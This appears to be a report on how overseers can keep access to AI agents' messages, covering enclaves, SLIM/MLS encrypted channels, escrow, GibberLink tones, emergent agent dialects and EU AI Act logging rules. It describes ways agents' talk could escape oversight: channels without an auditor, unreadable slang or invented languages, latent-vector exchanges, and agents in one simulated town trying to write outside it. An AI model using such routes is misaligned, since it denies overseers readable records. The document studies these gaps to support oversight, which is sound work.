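An enclave protects prompts better than a promise not to keep records. A provider that promises to delete prompts could still read them as they arrive, or change its policy later. With an enclave, the user's device checks the program before it sends anything. The provider can still refuse service or switch off the machine, but it can't secretly start reading the prompts. A hacker who breaks into the provider's ordinary systems won't find the text there, and a court can't obtain text from the provider that the provider can't read.

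Agents can use such services too. In the office-chair negotiation, end-to-end encryption left readable copies with two operators and two providers. If both models ran in enclaves, only the operators would still have readable copies. If the operators also moved the rest of their agents' software into enclaves, as the makers of TEE_HEE did, they could lock themselves out too. No organisation would then have a readable copy unless the software made one.

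A provider without a readable copy of the conversations can't search them afterwards. This matters for oversight because the provider may be the only party able to notice that 50 unrelated customers are making the same suspicious request.

### A log or a reader inside the enclave

The program in an enclave can also give an overseer access. The enclave protects whatever program it runs, including one that keeps a log, checks conversations for signs of serious misuse, or encrypts a copy of every message for a regulator. TEE_HEE's program was written to let its makers regain access after a week.

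An earlier Teleport project, Bobu's Magic Show, went further and kept a public record. *TEE-enabled Social Games* describes how an enclave let a character called Bobu post from participants' X accounts, with a program that limited how often Bobu could post. Every event, including the account and Bobu's post, went into a log on a blockchain, where altering it afterwards would be practically impossible. An operator who didn't want a public log could encrypt the entries so that only an overseer could read them.

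Attestation makes this kind of oversight easier for both users and the overseer to trust. Suppose a chatbot service has an automated reader in its enclave, which passes a conversation to a human reviewer only if it finds signs of a planned attack. Users can have an expert inspect the published program and confirm that it releases nothing else. The overseer can confirm that every conversation goes through the reader. With an ordinary service, both have to trust the company. The reader will still make mistakes, and will sometimes release innocent conversations.

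The machine's owner controls the network connection and could try to stop the log from reaching the overseer. The program can hold back each message until the log's storage service confirms that it has a copy. The owner can then block the agent's messages but can't let them through unrecorded. Removing the log from the program would change the program's measurement, which the overseer would notice at the next check.

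The overseer's key also needs protection, because anyone who steals it can read everything it unlocks. Two institutions could each hold half of the key, so that neither could read the log alone. An operator legally required to keep logs could do so this way without giving its own staff access to the conversations. But the program has to include logging from the start, because nobody can recover a message if the enclave deleted the only copy.

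## Encrypted messaging between agents: the SLIM protocol

An agent doesn't need an enclave to send private messages. Agents on ordinary machines can use end-to-end encryption, which Moltbook's private messages lacked.

SLIM (Secure Low-Latency Interactive Messaging) offers this kind of encryption to groups of agents. It comes from AGNTCY, an open-source project that builds infrastructure for agents. When it announced version 1.0, AGNTCY (2026) explained that the Agent2Agent standard defines what agents say to each other, and SLIM delivers the messages. An agent connects outwards to a routing node, a server that forwards messages, so its operator doesn't have to open a firewall to incoming connections. AGNTCY also intends SLIM to connect agents from different organisations.

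SLIM's encryption comes from Messaging Layer Security (MLS), an IETF standard for group messaging. SLIM itself is not a standard, and its current specification is a draft of 2 November 2026 by four Cisco engineers. The announcement of version 1.0 promised end-to-end encryption for all communication between agents, but *Secure Low-Latency Interactive Messaging (SLIM)* (Muscariello, Papalini and colleagues, 2026) makes MLS optional. Without MLS, the link to a routing node may still be encrypted, but the node removes that encryption and can read the message. A customer or regulator therefore can't tell who can read the messages just from knowing that a system uses SLIM.

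### From the first member to the first message

The members of an MLS group share a secret, and their software derives message keys from it. The secret changes whenever someone joins or leaves. *The Messaging Layer Security (MLS) Protocol* calls the period between two changes an epoch.

Suppose a hospital's agent has to arrange a patient's move to a rehabilitation clinic, together with the clinic's agent and an ambulance firm's agent. AGNTCY's *Groups* describes how SLIM would set up the channel:

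1. The hospital's agent creates a group in which it is the only member. This makes it the moderator, the one member that can invite and remove others.
2. It looks up the clinic's agent by name and invites it. The clinic's agent replies with a key package, which contains its identity and a public key.
3. The hospital's agent adds the newcomer and starts a new epoch. It encrypts the information the newcomer needs with the public key from the key package, and sends this as a welcome message. Only the clinic's agent has the private key that opens it.
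4. It admits the ambulance firm's agent in the same way. This time it also sends the clinic's agent a message called a commit, which announces the new member and moves the group to the next epoch.
5. The clinic's agent writes that a bed is free on Tuesday. Its software encrypts the message with a key that it uses only once, signs it, and hands it to a routing node, which forwards it to the other two.

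The software computes each one-time message key from a secret, then replaces that secret with a new one computed from the old. Nobody can run the calculation backwards, so a thief who copies today's secret can't decrypt yesterday's messages, provided the software deleted the old keys. Cryptographers call this forward secrecy.

None of these steps checks whether a member is an agent. Barnes and colleagues define a member by the keys it holds, so a person at the clinic who has its agent's keys could write the message about the bed.

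### When a member leaves

If the ambulance firm drops out, the hospital's agent sends a commit that removes the firm's agent. The commit carries fresh random data that only the remaining members can decrypt, and they mix it into the group's next secret. The firm's agent can keep the messages it has already decrypted, but it can't read any new ones. A replacement that joins an hour later can't read the earlier messages. Each member can therefore read only the messages sent while it belongs to the group.

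Sending the new data to each member separately would be slow in a large group, so MLS arranges the members in a tree in which each branch has its own keys. One encrypted copy can then serve half the group, another a quarter, and so on. Removing a member from a group of 50 may take about ten encrypted copies instead of 48.

Members also replace their own keys, typically every few hours or days. This locks out an intruder who copied an agent's keys but has since lost access to its machine.

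### What the routing nodes still see

MLS encrypts the content of a SLIM message but not the header that routing nodes use to deliver it. According to Muscariello and colleagues, this header includes the names of the sender and the destination. A second header identifies the session and the message. A routing node also sees the internet address of each machine that connects to it, and each message's arrival time and size.

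SLIM names can reveal a lot because they are readable and describe what they belong to. In a demonstration that AGNTCY drafted in April 2026, one channel is named acme/monitoring/security-incident. If Acme's agents suddenly send hundreds of messages to that channel, the owner of the routing node can guess that Acme has a security problem.

A designer can reduce these traces but not remove them all. In *The Messaging Layer Security (MLS) Architecture*, Beurdouche, Rescorla and colleagues mention padding, which adds meaningless data to a message to disguise its length. They also warn that a service that forwards the same message to a set of recipients can work out who belongs to the group. XMTP, another messaging network built on MLS, encrypts the recipients' names too, so its nodes can't see who is writing to whom.

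A routing node can also block messages, so an overseer with authority over the node could close a channel without being able to read it. The members might then move to another node.

### Who can read the messages

As in the office-chair negotiation, encryption doesn't keep out the members' operators or their model providers. If the harness keeps a log, anyone who can open it can read the messages without a key. Beurdouche and colleagues warn developers that applications often keep unencrypted messages, so an intruder on the device doesn't need to break the encryption. The main exception is an endpoint sealed in an enclave.

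A larger group has more of these readers, and each can see more than its own agent's messages, because every member receives every message. A provider that supplies the model for one of 50 agents may receive the whole conversation from the time that agent joined.

### The chance that a channel stays closed

A channel stays closed only as long as nobody who can read it discloses the contents. Suppose 50 operators each have one agent in a channel. Over a year, each has a 5 per cent chance of disclosing the messages, whether to a journalist, to a regulator or by accident, and each decides independently of the others. One operator keeps quiet with probability 0.95, and all 50 keep quiet with probability:

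0.95^50 ≈ 0.077

The channel therefore has about an 8 per cent chance of staying closed. With 14 operators, the chance would be roughly even. If a single operator runs all 50 agents, the chance is 95 per cent, because only one party can disclose anything. The number of agents does not affect the result.

The 5 per cent is made up, and the assumption of independence matters at least as much. Real operators may share an industry, a law firm or a reason to keep quiet, as the members of a price-fixing cartel do. Suppose that in nine years out of ten each operator has only a 1 per cent chance of disclosing, and that in the tenth year a scandal raises this to 41 per cent. The average is still 5 per cent, but the chance that the channel stays closed for a given year becomes:

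0.9 × 0.99^50 + 0.1 × 0.59^50 ≈ 0.54

This is seven times the earlier figure, although the average operator is no more discreet. If the operators always act together, the figure rises to 95 per cent, the same as if one operator ran all the agents. An overseer who relies on somebody talking should therefore count how many separate interests the operators have rather than how many companies are involved.

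The calculation also leaves out the model providers, who may have copies. It treats a company as one person, although several employees may be able to open the log. And it assumes that operators know what their agents are writing, but an operator who never looks at the log is unlikely to report anything.

### Logs and auditors

An overseer can arrange access in advance instead of waiting for a disclosure. The simplest way is to have an operator keep a log at the endpoint, which the law sometimes requires. This leaves the encryption unchanged, and an overseer with authority over a single operator can read everything that operator's agent received.

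But the operator keeps the log and could delete or edit it before an investigator arrives. Comparing it with another member's log would reveal many of the changes. On some services, a recipient can also use the signatures on MLS messages to prove to an outsider who sent a message.

The overseer can also join the group as an auditor. MLS doesn't let anyone add a member without informing the others, so they can see that the auditor is there. SLIM's makers evidently expect people in these channels. In AGNTCY's demonstration, a member called human-operator joins from a laptop. The agents have found a security flaw in web server software, and one of them has tried and failed to update the software. The person reads the exchange and approves taking the affected machine out of service.

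AGNTCY's *SLIM Channel Manager* describes a permanent service that acts as the moderator of every channel it creates. Because the service takes part in changes to the group's encryption keys, a company could probably extend it to record the messages, though AGNTCY doesn't present it as an auditor. It can already list its channels and their members, which would help a security team that doesn't know which channels its agents use. It can't change the membership of an owned channel without the owner's signature.

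An auditor can read only the messages sent in that group while the auditor is a member. Agents can belong to several groups at once, so they could continue a conversation in a group without an auditor. To make this harder, an operator could set its agents' software to join only groups that include the auditor and to stop sending if the auditor leaves.

### Key escrow

In key escrow, a third party such as a government agency holds copies of the keys. It can decrypt messages without asking or telling any member.

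Escrow fits badly with MLS, which protects old messages by deleting keys. To read a long conversation, the third party would have to receive new secrets at every epoch and store them for as long as it might want to read the messages. An attacker who had recorded the encrypted traffic and broke into that store could read years of messages from many groups. Splitting each key between two institutions would make the keys harder to steal, but every group's software would still have to send its secrets to someone outside the group.

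| | Log at an endpoint | Auditor in the group | Key escrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose cooperation the overseer needs | One operator | Whoever controls membership | The key holder |
| Whether members know of the access | Not necessarily | Yes | Not when it happens |
| What the overseer can read | What one agent received, while the log lasts | Messages sent while the auditor is a member | Recorded messages whose keys the third party has |
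| Main new risk | Theft of one operator's log | A break-in at the auditor's machine | Theft of the keys to many channels |

The argument over escrow is much older than AI agents. In 1993 the US government proposed the Clipper Chip, which would have given it access to encrypted communications, but later abandoned the plan (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2015, slides for *Keys Under Doormats*). Abelson and 14 other security researchers wrote the report when law enforcement agencies again asked for guaranteed access. They argue that, with millions of apps and services connected worldwide, such a requirement would probably create unforeseen security flaws that are hard to detect. They also ask who would govern a worldwide system and ensure it respected human rights. If a German hospital, an Indian laboratory and an American insurer shared a channel, three governments might each demand the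 keys.

The EFF, a digital rights group, has since joined more than 80 organisations, companies and experts in a letter against the European Commission's plans on encryption. The signatories argue that no technical method of lawful access to end-to-end encrypted messages preserves security and privacy. They include scanning messages on a user's own device, which avoids escrow but, in their view, creates new weaknesses.

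Supporters of lawful access reply that encryption shouldn't put evidence beyond the reach of a lawful investigation. CERT.at (2025), Austria's computer emergency response team, quotes the European Commission's figure that 85 per cent of criminal investigations now rely on electronic evidence. The Commission asked a group that includes police, encryption and human rights experts to look for methods of access that also protect cybersecurity, but it hasn't committed to escrow. Inside Privacy's *European Commission Publishes Its Plan to Enable More Effective Law Enforcement Access* found no sign that the plan includes a law requiring companies to break encryption. CERT.at considers the expert report behind the plan well argued, though only from law enforcement's point of view. It understands the investigators' frustration but thinks some of the proposals conflict with core principles of computer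 security.

Escrow's supporters have a point that logs and auditors can fail when every operator in a group is involved in the wrongdoing, since the group won't admit an auditor and its members may all delete their logs. But escrow would probably miss the same group, because SLIM is open source and its members could run a version that doesn't hand over keys. The people who stayed in the escrow system would mostly be those whose logs a court could have obtained anyway. Logs and auditors therefore seem the better choice for agents' channels, even though some determined groups will escape both.

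### The case for private channels

Businesses have ordinary reasons to keep their agents' messages private. The office-chair buyer's agent may tell a colleague's agent the highest price it can pay, which the seller would want to know. In AGNTCY's demonstration, the agents tell one another which machines have a known flaw, information that would help an attacker. AGNTCY stresses that such messages often cross cloud infrastructure that the operators don't control.

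The people agents serve may have even more at stake. The hospital's agent has to tell the clinic the patient's diagnosis, medicines and home address. The patient didn't choose the company that runs the routing node and may never have heard of it.

How an overseer gets access also affects these people. An auditor in the hospital's group would read about every patient, including the great majority whose transfers go smoothly. A log that stays closed until something goes wrong would intrude less, but an auditor reading along might notice a mistake in time to correct it. A permanent auditor is easier to justify for a company whose agents repair web servers than for a hospital.

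### Secrecy from the agent's own operator

All these reasons concern keeping information from outsiders. The patient needs protection from the routing node's owner, but not from the hospital, which already has the medical record. Encryption can hide the diagnosis from everyone outside the group while the hospital keeps a full log of what its agent wrote.

SLIM doesn't hide an agent's messages from its operator, because the agent's keys are on the operator's machine. If the operator stores a group's state so that it survives a restart, SLIM encrypts the stored copy with a key derived from the application's identity material, which the operator normally also controls. An agent with suitable tools could add its own encryption before sending a message, but the operator and the provider would usually still have the text the model wrote.

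Sometimes the person an agent serves has a good reason to keep something from the operator. An employee might ask the company's assistant to arrange an appointment at an addiction clinic, and the company could read the exchange. The company can protect the employee with controls like those Anthropic applies to the conversations it keeps. The employee's manager couldn't read it, but a reviewer could still find out what the agent told the clinic if something went wrong.

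## GibberLink and Emergence World: messages people can record but not follow

A log helps overseers only if they can understand it. GibberLink, a demonstration from 2025, turns an English conversation between two agents into tones that no listener can follow, although free software can turn the tones back into English. In Emergence World, a set of simulated towns, the agents wrote in English words, but human reviewers still couldn't follow many of the messages.

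### How GibberLink turns text into sound

Boris Starkov and Anton Pidkuiko created GibberLink at a programming contest in London, according to ElevenLabs' *What happens when two AI voice assistants have a conversation?*. ElevenLabs, which makes artificial voices, hosted the contest. In the demonstration, as eWeek describes it, an agent looking for a hotel room for a wedding starts out speaking English. When it turns out that the other party is also an AI, both switch to tones that sound like an old dial-up modem.

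The tones come from ggwave, a free program by Georgi Gerganov. Computers store each letter as a number. The letter H, for example, is 72, or 01001000 in binary. The program splits this into two groups of four digits, 0100 and 1000. Four binary digits can form 16 different groups, each with its own pitch. The program plays six groups at once as a chord, with a separate set of 16 pitches for each position, so one chord carries three letters. The receiving computer measures which pitches are present, looks up the groups and puts the letters back together. Extra data in the signal lets it repair letters garbled by background noise.

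ggwave sends only about 8 to 16 characters a second, while a person speaking 150 words a minute says about 15, although ElevenLabs' *Gibberlink* calls the exchanges "blisteringly fast". Any time saved would have to come mainly from not having to generate or recognise speech.

### A confirmation that anyone can give

*Gibberlink*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, explains what triggers the switch. Each agent has a command for changing to tones and is instructed to use it once it has identified the other party as an AI agent and that party has agreed to switch. The harness then ends the voice call and continues the same conversation through ggwave.

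Both conditions depend on what the other party says, so a person could phone the hotel's agent, claim to be an AI and agree to switch. Gerganov's public web page both produces and decodes the tones, so the person could type each message, play the sound into the phone and read the replies on the screen. This is even easier than a relay because the person doesn't need an agent.

The forum post invites readers to open that web page, play the video of the demonstration and watch the messages appear as text. Like Morse code, GibberLink uses no secret key, so anyone with a clear recording can decode the messages, even months later.

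Overseers don't need the recording, because the sending model writes ordinary text before ggwave converts it and the receiving model gets ordinary text afterwards, so both operators can keep a readable log. GibberLink shuts out people who listen to the call without the software. They could include a hotel supervisor who monitors calls and wants to step in before the agent agrees to a bad deal. The supervisor would need a live decoder, or a rule that the hotel's agents use only speech.

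### Ten agents to a town

Emergence, a New York company that develops agents, built Emergence World to study behaviour that appears only over days or weeks. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Did Not Invent a Secret Language* (2026) describes its agents, which have roles, memories and a currency, and vote on changes to their town's constitution. They can use more than 120 tools, including web browsing and running code, and they receive real news and New York's weather.

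The findings about language come from the second of two experiments, which put 80 agents into eight towns for 16 days. Seven towns each ran on a single model, and the eighth used a mix of them. Four of the models were American (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash), two were Chinese (DeepSeek v4 Pro and Qwen 3.7 Max) and one was French (Mistral Medium 3.5). The agents made more than 850,000 calls to their models, or about 660 per agent per day. The second experiment also added a central bank and a reputation system, which gave the agents more reason to talk about trust.

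The Guardian reported on 15 September 2026 that the agents had come to share phrases that nobody had taught them. Emergence gave these meanings:

| Phrase | Where it appeared | Reported meaning |
|---|---|---|
| "The ledger remembers" | Mistral agents | Your actions are on record and will affect your reputation |
| "Cold read" | Mixed town | A check by someone with no stake in the result |
| "Name-first" | Claude agents | Putting your own name to a claim and taking responsibility for it |
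| "Clean null" | OpenAI agents | A confirmed absence of any signal, which counts as evidence |
| "Forge-smith" | DeepSeek agents | An agent that builds tools for others |

The agents used "the ledger remembers" more than 5,000 times. If all of those uses came from the Mistral town, its ten agents each used the phrase an average of about 31 times a day. "Cold read" appeared 1,472 times.

Baronchelli (2026), in *Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems*, notes that nobody had told the agents to invent expressions or rewarded them for it. A shared expression saves agents from repeating the same explanation. In 2006, Baronchelli and colleagues had published a simple model of how a group can settle on a word without a leader, part of a line of work called the Naming Game.

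Three agents might need a name for an independent check. The first says "cold read" to the second, which adds the unfamiliar term to its vocabulary. When the two meet again, the second recognizes the term, and both drop any other names they had for the check. The second agent then uses it with the third. If such meetings continue, one name can displace all the others, even though no agent planned this or could see what the whole group was doing.

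### What the readers could not follow

According to SmarterArticles, human reviewers in the first days could not follow roughly 55 per cent of the messages from Gemini agents, 50 per cent from OpenAI's, over 40 per cent from Claude's and about 20 per cent from DeepSeek's. Messages from Qwen's and Mistral's agents remained broadly readable.

Mistral's agents therefore produced the most famous phrase but were still among the easiest to read. "The ledger remembers" is also fairly clear if you know the word "ledger". How often agents repeat a phrase is a poor measure of how far people have lost track of what the agents mean.

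Other messages were harder to follow. A Claude agent described "a paper that ate three cold hands and got more honest each time". A "cold hand" is an independent reviewer, so the document had gone through three independent reviews and become more candid after each. SmarterArticles uses such examples to argue that the agents were compressing their messages, and that a reader who learns the terms can recover the meaning.

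That seems right for the reviewed paper, but less so for a DeepSeek agent's remark that "demurrage plus oral memory equals a valve that can't be ghosted". Demurrage is a charge for holding on to an asset, and to ghost someone is to stop replying to them. Even with both words explained, it is hard to say what the valve does. Baronchelli points out that some messages used technical jargon that didn't clearly refer to anything. Those messages may have no precise meaning to recover.

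The percentages also depend on who was reading. Outsiders often miss much of what specialists say to one another, but they miss less as they become familiar with the work. SmarterArticles says the conversations were hard to follow "on first reading", so it is unclear how well the reviewers would have done with practice or a list of terms.

Emergence has published the agents' profiles, its configuration files and interactive replays of each town. As of September, it had not yet released the full transcripts, so outsiders could not check its definitions or repeat the count of unreadable messages. It also ran each town only once, so the gap between Gemini's 55 per cent and Mistral's much lower figure may reflect differences between the models or chance events in those two towns.

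Baronchelli notes that the study covered in Fernández de Lis (2026) has not shown that the agents deliberately hid their conversations or invented an entirely new language. The article's headline, *AI agents invent their own language to shut humans out*, therefore suggests a motive that the evidence doesn't support.

Satya Nitta, co-founder and executive chair of Emergence, drew a more useful lesson, that "observability is not the same thing as understandability". Emergence's staff owned the log, could read every message and controlled the software, so they weren't excluded in the sense used for Moltbook or encrypted channels. They could see which agent had written to which, and when, but for many messages they couldn't have told a regulator what the agents had agreed.

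### Why Moltbook's agents did not develop a dialect

Moltbook had far more agents than Emergence World, and some of them publicly proposed a private language. But *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026), a large study of the forum, found little sign that the agents' language was converging. Individual agents kept their own wording and hardly adapted to the agents they interacted with.

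The Naming Game suggests why, because it depends on agents meeting repeatedly and remembering what they heard. A town of ten agents has only 45 possible pairs, and each pair can meet many times over 16 days. Moltbook's roughly 185,000 active agents form about 17 billion possible pairs, and very few of their interactions went both ways. The towns also gave agents something to coordinate, such as a vote or a shared document, whereas an agent on Moltbook can finish its task without anyone understanding its post.

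The choice of models probably matters too. Agents that run the same model may tend to use the same metaphors, and seven of the eight towns used a single model. Operators on Moltbook used various models and gave their agents different characters. Downes (2026), in *AI agents are developing odd dialects humans struggle to follow*, reports that Emergence's agents developed less slang when different models shared a town. But only one town mixed models, and its agents still used "cold read" more than a thousand times.

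The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because the press quoted the phrases that had caught on. *AI agents in the wild spontaneously develop shared vocabularies* (2026) tracked the names that 44,845 agents or accounts coined in more than 2.5 million messages from eight simulated towns, 40 simpler simulations and a public social network. In every setting, agents coined many names, but few became shared. Agents were more likely to adopt a name they had been exposed to, and adoption was highest close to the agent that coined it. A forum as large as Moltbook could therefore contain small groups with their own terms while its language as a whole did not converge.

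Most of the names that spread across a town within hours identified tools and proposals, as one would expect if agents coin names to get work done. But in one town, a burst of new names appeared after the agents tried to write outside their simulation. An overseer could watch for such bursts without understanding the names, although a single case doesn't show how often they would signal trouble.

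### Facebook's bargaining programs

The idea of machines inventing a secret language was already familiar from 2017, when Facebook researchers trained two programs to bargain over books, hats and balls. Each item was worth a different number of points to each program, and neither knew the other's values. The programs first learned from human negotiations and then practised against each other.

Training made a program more likely to repeat whatever wording had preceded a favourable deal. If one program happened to write "to me" five times and its partner gave up the hats, the program became more likely to repeat the phrase in later negotiations. The partner was learning too, and could come to treat each extra "to me" as a firmer demand. The score counted only the points from the deal, so training gave the programs no incentive to return to correct English.

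Their messages turned into repetitive strings that looked like nonsense but won points. According to SmarterArticles, the researchers then changed the training to keep the output close to human language. Newspapers around the world reported that Facebook had shut down an AI in fear. Dhruv Batra, then a visiting researcher at Facebook, spent considerable effort correcting the story.

Emergence's agents picked up their phrases differently, by reading and remembering one another's messages, without any reward for doing so. An operator can probably reduce that kind of slang by changing the agents' instructions or clearing their memories. Drift like that in Facebook's programs becomes part of the model, so correcting it takes more training. Developers could cause such drift again if they train agents in groups and reward them only for finishing a task quickly.

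### A language that newcomers can learn

*GlossoGen* (2026) comes closer to the secret language described in headlines. Its experiments put agents in a simulated emergency where each had only part of the necessary information and a budget limited how much they could communicate. In some versions, the agents could discuss afterwards what had gone wrong. When agents using capable models had both a tight budget and these discussions, they developed new languages that were not English.

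These languages had rules for forming words and sentences, so agents could use them to describe new things. As an invented example, if "ka" means fire and "ti" means upstairs, an agent that has heard them only separately can understand "kati". To follow such a language, a reader would need the rules as well as a list of known phrases.

Elias Stengel-Eskin of the University of Texas at Austin and Simon Kirby of the University of Edinburgh led the project, according to Schmidt Sciences' *AI Agents Evolve Their Own Languages* (2026). Operators pay for each token a model reads or writes, so they have a reason to limit messages. The results raise the concern that a company trying only to cut costs might end up with logs that nobody there can read.

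In the experiments, however, new agents could learn these languages, and so could some models too weak to create one. An overseer's model might therefore be able to learn such a language if it had enough messages and could see what the agents were doing when they sent them.

### Messages that never become text

A model works internally with long lists of numbers and turns them into words only at the end. In some systems that researchers built in 2025 and 2026, one model passes these numbers directly to another. The models don't have to write or read a message, and the numbers can preserve detail that a short message would leave out. However, this exchange produces no text to log. An operator could save the numbers, but they take up far more space than text, and an investigator would need the same models and specialised tools even to try to interpret them. The method also requires access to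 the inside of both models, so two companies whose agents use ordinary commercial services can't adopt it by accident. An overseer who needs a readable record can require agents to exchange text.

### Plain language and glossaries

The simplest remedy is to require plain English. An operator can put this in the agents' instructions, and a developer can reward it during training, much as Facebook's researchers did. The *GlossoGen* results suggest that the operator should also relax any tight limit on messages, or the agents will still have a reason to abbreviate. Longer messages cost more, but for many companies the extra expense would matter less than having a log they can use in a dispute.

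A rule requiring plain language works better against invented words than against ordinary words with new meanings. "Cold read" would pass any spelling check, and a person who knew the phrase from acting or sales might misunderstand it without noticing. Text that looks like ordinary English can also carry other information that human readers miss.

An operator can also have agents define each new term in a shared glossary before they use it. Someone who joined the mixed town on the tenth day could then look up "cold read" instead of working it out from hundreds of messages. Software could hold back any message with an unfamiliar term that has no entry, though it would miss familiar words used with new meanings.

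Glossaries go out of date as meanings shift. An agent might first use "cold read" for a check by an outsider and later for any quick check, which could mislead someone relying on the review. A glossary from one company may also be useless at another. In follow-up experiments for *AI agents in the wild spontaneously develop shared vocabularies*, independent groups settled on different names for the same kinds of objects.

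### Translation by another model

An overseer can ask another model to translate recorded messages. The model can read a log much faster than a person can, including the earlier messages in which the agents first used a term. Tony Thorne, who directs an archive of slang and new language at King's College London, read some of Emergence's transcripts for the Guardian and compared them to *Finnegans Wake*. In *LANGUAGE AND INNOVATION* (2026), Thorne describes asking ChatGPT for its reaction to the report and its examples. ChatGPT replied in part that agents can create words, share their meanings and pass them on to other groups. This reply is a fair summary of the report, but it isn't independent evidence of what any phrase meant.

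The main danger is a translation that is fluent but wrong. A model that has to explain "the valve that can't be ghosted" will probably produce a sensible sentence about money, whether or not the agents meant anything by it. The translator must therefore be allowed to mark a message as unclear. An overseer can test whether it does this by mixing in fake messages made of the agents' terms in random order. If the translator confidently explains those too, its other translations deserve less trust.

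A better check is to compare the translation with the agents' logged actions. If a message is translated as saying that a paper passed three independent reviews, the log should show that three agents who didn't help write the paper opened it. If only one did, either the translation is wrong or the agent's statement was false. This check works only for messages about things that leave a trace, so it can't verify plans the agents haven't yet carried out.

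An overseer can also test whether a translation preserves what the agents needed to know. Suppose a simulated emergency has four possible responses, and new agents that have learned the language choose correctly 90 per cent of the time after reading the original messages. If other new agents who read only the English translation also score close to 90 per cent, the translation has kept nearly everything that matters for the task. A score of 50 per cent would mean it has lost a good deal, since guessing would give 25. But the translation could omit an aside unrelated to the emergency without affecting the score.

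A second translation model from another company would catch some errors, though both models may produce the same plausible mistranslation. If experts who know the agents' work also check 200 translations chosen at random and find no mistakes, the true error rate is probably below 1.5 per cent. In a log of 10,000 messages, that still allows up to 150 mistranslations, one of which might be the message in which two agents agreed to fix a price. It therefore makes sense to check every translation that would lead to an accusation or clear someone of one.

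All of these checks require the original messages. If an operator stored only the translations to save space, a later investigator would have no way to find the errors.

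## Written rules on access: the EU AI Act and Anthropic's constitution

The EU AI Act will require some companies to keep records of what their agents do, whichever model the agents run on. Anthropic's constitution, which describes how its Claude models should behave and why, applies to the models themselves and includes guidance on messages to other agents.

### Which systems the EU's log rules cover

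The EU AI Act, a 2024 regulation, requires logs and human oversight only for high-risk systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses such as recruitment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. Annex I covers AI built into products that have their own EU safety rules, such as lifts. Neither list covers the office-chair buyer's agent or a typical agent on Moltbook, so these duties don't apply to their operators.

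Even a recruitment system can be exempt from the duties if it does only a narrow or preparatory task that doesn't materially influence the decision. An agent that only books interview rooms would probably be exempt, but one that ranks applicants would not, because ranking involves profiling, which the exemption never covers.

The duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026. An amendment postponing them came into force six days before that date, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They now apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, including those used in employment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into products. The logging rule did not change. The current *Article 12* has the same wording as the European Commission's *Article 12*, a copy from before the amendment.

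Under Article 111, a system that is on sale before the start date comes under the duties only if its design later changes significantly. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the amendment clarified the scope of this grace period. The condition matters for agents because a developer may replace the language model inside a hiring agent every few months, and the Act doesn't specify whether that counts as a significant design change or routine maintenance.

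### Who has to keep the logs

Suppose a haulage firm uses an AI agent to hire an accountant. A recruitment agency's agent proposes three candidates, and the two agents negotiate over salaries and start dates. The haulage firm bought its agent from a software developer, and the agent runs on another company's model.

The Act puts duties on both the developer (the "provider") and the haulage firm (the "deployer"). Under Article 12, the developer must build a system that can automatically record events throughout the system's lifetime. Under Articles 19 and 26, the developer and the firm must each keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Other laws, particularly on data protection, can change that period.

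| Party | Duty to keep logs of the negotiation |
|---|---|
| Haulage firm | At least six months, for logs it controls |
| Developer of the hiring agent | At least six months, for logs it controls |
| Company that runs the model | None under these articles, unless it also developed the hiring agent |
| Recruitment agency | A separate log of its own agent, if that agent is also high-risk |
| Candidate who uses a personal assistant to negotiate | None, because the Act doesn't treat private users as deployers |

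The two articles cover only logs under a company's control. If the two agents talk through an online marketplace, the marketplace may hold the only complete record, and neither article requires it to keep one. The firm can't count on the company that runs the model to have a copy either, since OpenAI and Anthropic normally delete business customers' data within about 30 days.

Six months may also be too short for someone who learns of a problem late. A candidate who was rejected on 10 January and first suspects discrimination in September may find that the firm deleted the log in July. A regulator could argue that a suitable period for hiring is longer than the six-month minimum, but the Act doesn't specify one.

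### What a log has to contain

Article 12 requires the system to be able to record events relevant to identifying risks and substantial changes, to the developer's monitoring after sale, and to the operator's monitoring during use. The article doesn't list which events a hiring agent must be able to record, and it doesn't mention messages.

In the haulage firm's negotiation, the hiring agent ranks one candidate first at 10:00. At 10:04 the agency's agent mentions that the candidate is expecting a child in May, and at 10:05 the hiring agent moves her to third place. A log of times and rankings would show that she dropped two places after a message arrived, but it would leave out the message's text, which suggests the reason.

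Discrimination against a pregnant applicant is a clear risk to fundamental rights, so the log should record the change in ranking. The purpose of the rule also supports keeping the message that preceded the change. But Article 12 does not require a full copy of every message, and a firm could argue that a short summary is enough.

The same article supports that argument, because it is much more specific about systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. Logs for these systems must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. Legislators could have written a similar list for hiring but did not. Companies can easily miss this distinction. For example, the unfinished compliance notes in BAUER GROUP's *Record-Keeping* present much the same list as the minimum for all high-risk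 systems.

Data protection law also discourages firms from storing more personal information than they need. The message about the pregnancy is sensitive, and keeping it puts the candidate at further risk if someone steals the log. The most sensible reading is that a firm should keep the full text of messages that could have affected a decision about a person, strictly limit who can open them, and may keep less about room bookings. No regulator has had to decide this yet, because the duty has not taken effect.

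*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) argues that even detailed logs of inputs, outputs and tool use are not enough for high-risk work that people and AI systems share. Many serious failures come from confusion over who delegated what to whom, or from oversight that nobody carried out. By that standard, the haulage firm would also need to record who authorised the agent to offer up to 52,000 euros, and whether the recruiter who approved the final ranking had seen the message about the pregnancy. These records would make the log far more useful to an investigator, although Article 12 doesn't explicitly require them.

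### Whether anyone must be able to understand the messages

Under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, a developer must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to notice anomalies, interpret the system's output correctly, override that output and stop the system. Under Article 26, the operator must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority.

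The Act's definition of an AI system lists "content" as a possible output, so a message from the hiring agent probably counts as output. If the agent wrote to the agency in a language like those in the *GlossoGen* experiments, and nobody at the firm could interpret it, the firm and the developer would have trouble showing that their oversight was effective. Tones like GibberLink's would not cause this problem as long as the log contained the text.

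The rules are less clear about the messages the hiring agent receives. The agency's agent writes them, and the haulage firm can't redesign the agency's system. The firm still has to monitor its own agent, which is hard if it can't understand half the conversation. Article 14 requires measures proportionate to the risk, but doesn't set a standard for readability or specify how quickly a person must be able to follow an exchange.

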